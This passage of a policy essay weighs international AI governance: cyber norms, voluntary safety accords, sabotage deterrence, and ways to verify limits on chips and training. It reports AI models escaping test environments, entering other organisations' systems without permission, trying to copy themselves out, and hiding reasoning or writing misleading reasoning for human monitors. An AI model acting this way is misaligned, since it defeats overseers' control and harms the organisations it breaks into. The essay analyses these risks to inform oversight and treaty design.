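This counts against the norms, but it does not prove that they have no effect, because nobody can count the attacks that governments considered and rejected. A good study would compare attacks on protected and unprotected targets before and after 2015. But it would have to rely on incidents that victims noticed and disclosed, so an apparent increase might only mean that victims had become better at detecting intruders. Dubber and Lazar write that formal efforts to set cyber norms have a record of failure, while informal ones have had some gradual success, but they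 take this from a book by Michael Fischerkeller and two co-authors and offer no data of their own.

Researchers have better data on a bilateral promise. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported a steep fall in the number of networks compromised by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China.

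But the fall in intrusions had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that China's military reforms, public exposure of its hackers and American pressure had contributed. The firm could count only the intrusions it could see, and some groups may have become better at hiding. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

The promise may still have helped for a time. It was narrow and both leaders made it personally, so a breach would have been embarrassing. But in the weeks before they made it, the US government had been preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, and the data cannot show how much of any effect came from the promise rather than the threat of sanctions.

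## Whether high-level machine intelligence needs binding rules now

A limit on high-level machine intelligence would cover something nobody has built, whereas a promise to stop stealing trade secrets covers something states already do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that even the strongest internal models at the two companies do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. Governments could therefore still agree on rules before such a system is built. They disagree about whether to try now or wait until they know more about what they would be regulating.

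### Why delay may be dangerous

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead without making anyone safer, because its rivals can carry on. All of them might prefer a general slowdown, but none has much reason to go first. A binding rule would give each a reason to expect the others to slow down too.

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival developers. Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) that the rivals may be hard to persuade. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Governments also worry about falling behind rivals. Fortune (2026) reported that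 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI in May because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He later signed an order that kept cooperation with the government voluntary.

OpenAI has paused some training despite competition. On 18 August it said it was slowing some of its most advanced training. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it said it did so because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that its Astra model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, such training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central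 system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These measures show that a company can act quickly, but OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what had to change before it resumed. Both pauses were also short. Nobody knows whether the company would accept a year's pause while a competitor kept training.

Outsiders know least about the strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful unreleased models can be safely released. They also said that some of these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Researchers described models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some insiders think the problems can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

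The sources are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the article does not show how common these fears are. But the companies' own disclosures support them. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar accidents.

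Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would reduce the risk of customer misuse, but it would weaken any law that applies only once a company puts a model on the market. Anthropic told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. A treaty on high-level machine intelligence would therefore have to cover training and internal use, or it could miss the systems that matter most.

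Treaties also take years to negotiate and bring into force. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. States voted in 2019 to start drafting the UN Cybercrime Convention, which has still not taken effect. If governments start negotiating only after a disaster, the treaty will arrive years later, which may be too late to contain an uncontrolled system.

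The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in 1980. A technology is easy to control early in its life, when nobody knows enough about the harm to justify control, but controlling it has become expensive and difficult by the time the harm is plain. Supporters of early rules accept that they would be acting on poor information. They think regulating too early is a less serious mistake than regulating too late, because governments can relax an unnecessary rule but may be unable to withdraw a dangerous machine.

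### Sabotage in place of rules

A government that cannot get a rival to accept limits may try to impose them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They reason that a state close to superintelligence would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or failed, because success could bring overwhelming military power and failure could release a system nobody controls. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the threat of sabotage should deter leading states from a reckless bid for dominance.

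A rival might escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training, then to cyberattacks on the power or cooling of its data centres, and finally to bombing the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading states are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

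The comparison with the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, which the name recalls, is weak in one important respect. A government that suffers a nuclear attack knows it and can retaliate afterwards. A government considering sabotage would have to judge from outside, during training, whether a project had gone too far, and two governments could easily disagree. The threat of sabotage also gives a state good reason to hide its project and keep spare copies, which would make its rivals more nervous.

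The last of these steps would be difficult to reconcile with the UN Charter. In the earlier example, the system of a company in State A tried to copy itself out during tests in March and escaped in June. If State B's spies had learned of the tests in April and State B had bombed the company's data centre in May, the bombing might have prevented the escape, but it would almost certainly have been unlawful.

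Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On the strictest reading, State B must wait until an attack begins. Governments that accept self-defence against an imminent attack usually take their standard from the *Caroline* affair. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

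State B could not meet that standard, because it had weeks to deliberate and could have published the test results, demanded a halt or gone to the Security Council. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts accepted a looser test, which requires that the victim be about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. This test suits a technology that may be unstoppable once finished. But it also requires an attacker clearly committed to an armed attack, and State A had not decided to attack anyone. An accidental escape may not even be an armed attack, since no state sent the system anywhere.

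A rival's growing power is not enough to justify an attack either. In June 1981 Israel bombed the Osirak nuclear reactor near Baghdad, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. But the Council imposed no sanctions, which may matter more than the condemnation to a government considering bombing a data centre.

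State B could not plead necessity for the bombing, because the International Law Commission's articles do not allow that plea for breaches of the most fundamental rules, including the ban on aggression. The plea might be available for sabotage that involved no force, such as secretly corrupting training data, but State B would need strong evidence of the danger. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers justified abandoning work on a joint dam project on the Danube, partly because those dangers were too uncertain. If State A had breached a duty to prevent harm, State B might instead call its sabotage a countermeasure. It would normally have to ask State A to comply first, which would warn State A that it might act.

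A government that followed the advice to publicise its bombing plans could breach the UN Charter before carrying them out. The International Court of Justice said in its Nuclear Weapons opinion that if a particular use of force would be unlawful, a declared readiness to use it would be an unlawful threat.

Supporters of early rules conclude that states need a lawful way to get a dangerous project stopped. Their argument is persuasive if an agreement would reassure rivals better than spying does. But opponents can cite the same theory, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect deterrence to restrain states without a treaty.

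### The case for waiting

Opponents of early rules can accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still think that a treaty written in 2027 would regulate the wrong thing.

A good early rule needs a limit that people can recognise. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review of three books on technology and power, discusses the British fertility treatment law that banned experiments on human embryos more than fourteen days after fertilisation. People disagreed about the number, but a laboratory could tell when it had broken the rule. High-level machine intelligence has no equivalent, because definitions of it conflict and limits on training compute go out of date.

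Early rules may also make present mistakes permanent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers document the safety of any frontier training run before continuing it if the run uses reinforcement learning, a method in which models learn by trial and error. Ideally the document would be a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. But OpenAI describes this as an aspiration, acknowledges that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and expects its guidelines to change. A treaty that required a rigorous safety case next year might in effect ban such training, while one that accepted a poor safety case could give dangerous training official approval.

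Rivals may also cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret until defectors exposed the programme. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) draws lessons for AI from this and other security agreements. An Iranian opposition group, not international inspectors, revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine. If one state kept an AI agreement while another secretly broke it, the first could lose the race it had hoped to avoid by signing.

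A treaty could do harm even if everyone obeyed it. Chesterman observes that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said at a summit on AI safety there in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A freeze that suited countries with powerful models could leave other countries permanently behind.

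National law and voluntary commitments can change much faster than a treaty. A government can revise its own regulations without needing other governments to agree. Six American companies signed a safety accord at the White House eleven weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, while diplomats working on autonomous weapons have talked for over a decade without agreeing whether to write binding law.

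These objections are strongest against a ban on high-level machine intelligence. A duty to report a model's escape would not require defining that term, and it would not stop poorer countries from building anything. The argument about speed is also weaker than it sounds, because a company can abandon a voluntary measure as quickly as it adopted it.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

Two voluntary agreements in the autumn of 2026 offer some evidence of what companies and governments will accept without binding law.

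| | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
| Signers | President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX | Nine governments, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Training and internal use | Monitor models' abilities and aims, and keep them from hacking other systems | Have a way to shut down models, including during training and internal use |
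| Outside checks | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Independent evaluators test models "where appropriate" |
| Serious incidents | A board committee receives reports from the auditors and the teams running the controls | Signers recognise the value of sharing timely information |
| Limit on capability | None | None |
| Penalty for breach | None | None |

The Accord applies during training, which most binding law does not cover. But the companies run the controls, choose the auditors and appoint the board members who receive the reports. Government inspectors have no role, and nobody outside a company can order it to stop. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Safety advocates replied that this is not the same as enforceable, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

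The signers left room for later laws or regulations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as a finished job. Reuters reported that the White House later said, on 3 December, that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards to follow by 31 January 2027.

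The Paris Call covers more subjects in looser language. Its most useful promise is probably the shutdown mechanism, but the text, reproduced in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), limits it to operations "within their control". The mechanism would therefore not help much with a system that had already copied itself to rented servers abroad. Developers would support independent testing where it was appropriate, proportionate and consistent with existing practices, and a company could cite any of these conditions to decline a test.

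Governments that signed the Paris Call promised safe channels for whistleblowers, which could be valuable if employees' fears are well founded. They also recognised that the law should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Few texts on AI mention this, but recognising the need does not give victims a right to compensation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks means of enforcement.

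Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the American text and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the American text. The US government did not sign the Paris Call, and no Chinese company or government body signed either text. A race between the United States and China could therefore continue even if every signatory kept its commitments.

### What governments want from a global framework

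In November 2026, the US government accepted some AI safeguards but opposed strict regulation. Early in the month, Trump told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. An agreement that bound China equally would, in principle, address the worry about falling behind, but not an objection to regulation itself. The American public seems more cautious. In a September poll cited by The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development.

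China's stated position is more favorable to international institutions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control at all times and supports UN talks on an international body to govern it. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Neither proposal includes foreign inspection of Chinese developers or a limit on their strongest models. The Initiative also opposes exclusive groups and supply-chain barriers, an apparent reference to American limits on chip exports. China would therefore presumably resist a treaty that withheld chips from non-members, at least unless it had helped write the terms.

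UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed the most ambitious timetable, asking countries on 23 November to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the companies that build these systems must also be accountable.

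According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres called in the same speech for a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons but only a "multilateral framework" for AI risks. He did not clearly ask for a treaty on advanced AI, and he may have chosen the softer phrase because more governments can accept it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold the other governments to the deadline.

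Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI safety and that Britain wants to take international norms on AI to the G20 in 2027. G20 declarations are not binding.

In 2025, Chesterman found "no appetite" among states for anything as elaborate as the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he had argued for an international AI agency himself in 2021. He notes that states outside the EU have been wary of regulating AI for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Companies build nearly all the leading models, but the UN is poorly suited to giving them a direct role. Eisenhower proposed the atomic agency after people had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had produced no comparable evidence of harm by 2025.

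The escapes of 2026 have changed this a little. They evidently helped bring companies and heads of government into talks, though they caused nothing like the destruction of a city. Chesterman also argued that technology companies have the power to restrain AI but no interest in doing so if it reduces their profits. That now looks too simple, since the heads of some leading developers have asked for a slowdown, but it still describes the companies that want to press ahead.

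### What evidence should change minds

People who want binding rules now should worry less if companies follow voluntary controls even when doing so is against their commercial interests. A good test would be whether a company stops work on a valuable project after an auditor finds a serious fault, even though a rival carries on. Several generations of more capable models without an escape would also be reassuring, if outsiders could confirm that none had escaped. The White House's deadlines allow an easier test much sooner. If the companies have not hired credible auditors by January, there is less reason to trust them to keep the harder promises.

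People who want to wait before adopting binding rules should reconsider if a company hides a model's escape, or resumes training against its auditor's advice because a competitor has moved ahead. They should also reconsider if a state sabotages a foreign AI project, because that would mean deterrence had failed to keep the competition stable. Definitions would be less of a problem if researchers found a measurement that reliably predicted when a model would become uncontrollable.

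A few companies and intelligence services would hold most of this evidence at first. A binding duty to report serious incidents, including those during training and internal use, would reveal some of it. Supporters of waiting have a good reason to accept at least that rule now, because their case depends on governments learning more before they decide.

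## Whether new duties could be verified and enforced

A government that had promised to report serious AI incidents could still hide one, so other governments would want a way to check. Checking is easier when there is something physical to look for. A missile has to be built in a factory and can only be in one place at a time, and a large AI data centre fills a building and uses as much electricity as a small town. A hacking tool is harder to find because it is a file that can be copied and stored on many computers.

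### Why inspectors cannot count cyber tools

Under the first START treaty on nuclear weapons, inspectors could stay permanently at certain sites and examine every vehicle or container large enough to hold something the treaty limited, according to Wasil and colleagues. Such inspections do not work for software, because a cyber command could delete a tool in front of inspectors and keep a copy in another building. It could also test the tool on a private network, whereas rivals can watch a missile test from space.

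States also have a good reason to refuse inspection, because disclosing a cyber tool ruins it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that robust agreements restricting the production of cyber weapons are infeasible, since states can develop and stockpile them in secret. General-purpose AI models make verification harder still, because even a full list of an army's software would not reveal what the army could do with it.

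### Cyber duties that leave evidence

Using a tool leaves more evidence than possessing one. If State A's agent shuts down State B's power station, State B's engineers notice at once and can preserve the records. They can show that someone broke a ban on disabling power grids, though they may never prove who did.

Other duties can be verified without establishing who launched the attack. Suppose State B warns State C that an agent is attacking from a server on State C's territory. Both governments know when the warning arrived, and State B can see whether the attack stops. If the attack continues for a week, State C has to explain how it tried to stop it.

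If developers had a duty to report escaped agents, governments could check compliance by comparing developers' reports with victims' reports. After the Hugging Face break-in, the victim and OpenAI each disclosed their part of the incident. If victims and developers both had to report to one office, an intrusion that no developer had reported would be a reason to investigate. This would not catch an agent whose victims never noticed it.

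A state's compliance with a duty to log an agent's commands can be checked only after something has gone wrong. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that an agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself. State A would then break the rule by failing to produce the log, whatever the log contained. It could still forge one, unless a company had hosted the model and kept its own records. A rule that an officer must approve each target has the same weakness, because State A holds all the evidence.

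### Checking the data centres that states declare

For AI training, Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared computing follows the rules, and checking that no computing is undeclared. A violator will evade whichever check is weaker, so doing only one well is not enough.

Inspectors can already visit a declared data centre and count the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. A visit also reveals little about what the chips are doing, because a rack training a forbidden model looks much like one forecasting the weather.

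Researchers therefore want instruments that record the work itself without giving away a company's secrets. In one design that Harack and colleagues describe, devices on the data centre's network produce cryptographic commitments for all data passing through. Each commitment is a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The developer later submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check that the data matches the commitments, test whether the work was legal, and release only the result.

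These devices are "off-chip": they sit outside the AI chips, so they can be added to existing data centres. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install some of them within months, but acknowledge that nobody knows what a large network of them would cost. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording at a simpler place, the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would still need a way to establish from these raw records what the chips had done.

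The alternative is to have the chips report on themselves. Some leading chips already have a version of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and of confidential computing, which lets two parties run a program on data that neither can see. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat the current versions. New features would take years to spread because companies would have to replace their old chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so neither China nor the United States could be sure that the other's chips reported accurately.

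Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Verification methods were still immature in 2026, and the most thorough level of auditing described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which involves short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, was not yet feasible.

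Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology. Baker and colleagues count them among the methods closest to ready, but warn that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Employees of a secret military project, especially under an authoritarian government, would take a far greater risk by talking than the people who described Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models to a reporter. These methods would therefore probably reveal more about American projects than about Chinese ones.

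### Finding the chips that states hide

A chip register would list every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to make them, and that three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few factories could record each new chip as it left.

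Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest.

A register also has to show that a chip is still where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists site visits as an established method and video tours as a fairly established one. A newer idea is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the signal goes there and back within five milliseconds, the chip must be within about 500 kilometres of the server. The server must be sure that this particular chip sent the reply, which again requires secure hardware. Governments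 could test such methods on export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

Satellites can search for hidden data centres without the host country's permission. The best clue is cooling equipment. About 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 use 10 megawatts and fit into a fairly small building, but they need cooling towers that a building of that size rarely has. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like the units on the roofs of hospitals and supermarkets. In one test, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, though the sample contained only four smaller ones.

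Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. The world has somewhere between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. But millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much power as a 0.1-megawatt data centre, which can run about 100 chips.

### How many chips a violation needs

The trillion-parameter model used earlier as an example takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, and the training lasts 100 days:

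1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 35,000 chips

If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computation, about 3,500 chips are enough. The last row of the table shows the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Chance of finding a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 35,000 | 35 megawatts | Good, unless the owner disguises it well |
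| 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,500 | 3.5 megawatts | Poor from outside |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Very poor; the chips fit into about three shipping containers |

A violator willing to train slowly could cheat with existing methods. About 9,500 chips could complete the largest of these training runs in a year while drawing just under 10 megawatts. The violator could also spread the chips over several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this would reduce developers' efficiency only slightly, and conclude that the rules would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

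Inspectors could not be certain even about large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, and the roughly one million untraceable chips would be enough for almost 29 clusters of 35,000. A register is the better protection because it tracks each chip from the factory, even to a small building, but it covers only chips made after the register begins.

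### What better methods do to a threshold

Two sources together suggest that the tenfold gain would take between one and four years. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but describes the estimates as very uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the gain by training small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the result may not apply to frontier models.

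Patel and Han's result matters for inspectors because data is hard to police. A developer can improve its data without buying any chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that inspectors could review training data for forbidden improvements, such as too much text written by other AI models, but says that such improvements would probably be difficult to define. The review would also cover only chips that inspectors already monitor, so it could not rule out research in small secret data centres.

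Progress in AI may have sped up recently. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, analysed data that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. On OpenAI's scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

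Loss also falls when a developer uses more computing, so this does not mean that training has become seven times as efficient. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the less dramatic explanation that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If much of the improvement came from larger training runs, a compute threshold would have caught them, but it would have missed much of an improvement that came from better methods. The loss figures alone do not show which explanation is right.

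OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by loss and base shared safety standards on the results. His counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a series of limits on loss, each of which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits would not go out of date when methods improved, because loss measures the model and not the effort that went into it.

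Kaplan supports shared measures but notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. This omission is large, according to figures in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026): OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A limit on loss would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Inspectors could measure loss only for models that developers handed over, so the limit would not reveal secret ones.

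Open-weight models create a different problem for a threshold. They trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by only months, and people can run and adapt a published model with far fewer chips than its training took. Checks on training will not prevent this, so a limit on training would also need a rule on publishing and protecting weights.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They think verification should be used to oversee the most advanced work, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Their methods are for computing that uses thousands of chips for months, and a ban that starts at 290 chips would require much more extensive verification.

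### What earlier inspectors found and missed

Experience with other weapons supports the worry about undeclared sites. IAEA inspectors found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations only after an opposition group revealed where to look.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people and prepared some of its germs for use in long-range missiles. It began in 1973, but the first of the two defectors who exposed it did not leave until 1989. This weakens the hope that whistleblowers will reveal a secret AI project, which might need only a few hundred people.

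Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The US ambassador argued that a country could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also worried that inspections could expose companies' secrets. Both objections would apply to AI, where small data centres are common and a model's weights may be worth billions.

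The short-notice inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are formally a stronger power. But no member has ever requested one, probably because accusing another government so openly would damage relations. An AI treaty might work better with frequent routine visits, since these don't imply an accusation.

START worked well for years because both sides wanted to know what the other had and missiles are hard to hide. But inspections under its successor ended when relations collapsed over Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could any longer confirm this by visiting the other's bases.

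### Penalties

If inspectors find a violation, other states have to decide how to respond. Much of the evidence will be ambiguous, such as a power bill that seems too high. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for an explanation, then closer monitoring, a temporary pause at the suspected site and partial penalties.

Countermeasures require proof of who broke the rule. Proof is usually easier to obtain for AI training than for a cyber operation, because data centres have fixed locations. But the obvious response to a rival's secret training is to resume one's own, which would restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

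Refusing to sell chips would hurt most countries, since they cannot make their own, but it would work slowly because a state keeps the chips it already has. It would be weakest against the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has less left to withhold, and it is hard to imagine Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cutting off the United States.

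Export controls also depend on governments agreeing about what to control. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that coordinates controls on arms and technology with military uses, decide by consensus. Russia has blocked updates to the group's control lists, so other members have introduced controls of their own. An AI agreement with the same rule could not update its list of controlled chips if one member objected.

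Both the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectors rely on the UN Security Council for the heaviest penalties. The Council imposed sanctions on Iran when the permanent members agreed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, but Russia's vetoes protected it. The convention's other members suspended some of Syria's rights only in 2021.

When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it agreed that if a party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto would therefore restore the sanctions rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the UN brought the sanctions back the next month, though Russia and China refused to accept the result. An AI treaty could copy the procedure if the permanent members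 agreed to it beforehand, but the United States and China are unlikely to accept automatic sanctions against themselves.

Good inspections do not guarantee that an agreement will survive. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while the IAEA was still confirming Iran's compliance. Iran continued to comply for a time, then gradually stopped.

### Which duties pass the test

| Proposed duty | Evidence of a breach | Whether others could check it in late 2026 |
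|---|---|---|
| Not to build or stockpile cyber tools | Almost none | No |
| To have a person approve each target | The state's own files | No |
| Not to disable hospitals or power grids | The damage, plus proof of who caused it | Partly |
| To act on a warning about an agent on one's territory | The time of the warning and what happened next | Mostly |
| To report an escaped agent or model | An intrusion that no owner has reported | Partly |
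| To declare large data centres | Chip sales, satellite images and power use | Mostly, above about 10 megawatts |
| To keep declared training under a limit | Records from devices in the data centre | Not until engineers have built and tested the devices |
| To stop small training runs and secret research | Defectors and spies | No |

States could now verify only modest duties, none of which would prevent a government from building high-level machine intelligence. But requiring states to declare large data centres and report escapes would give other governments some warning, and a state that failed to do either would risk exposure by someone outside its control.

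A limit on AI training is plausible later if governments start preparing early. Every year without a chip register adds chips that inspectors will have to trace, while better training methods reduce the number needed to break the limit. Governments could begin recording chip production before they agree on a limit, because the register works the same way whatever limit they choose.
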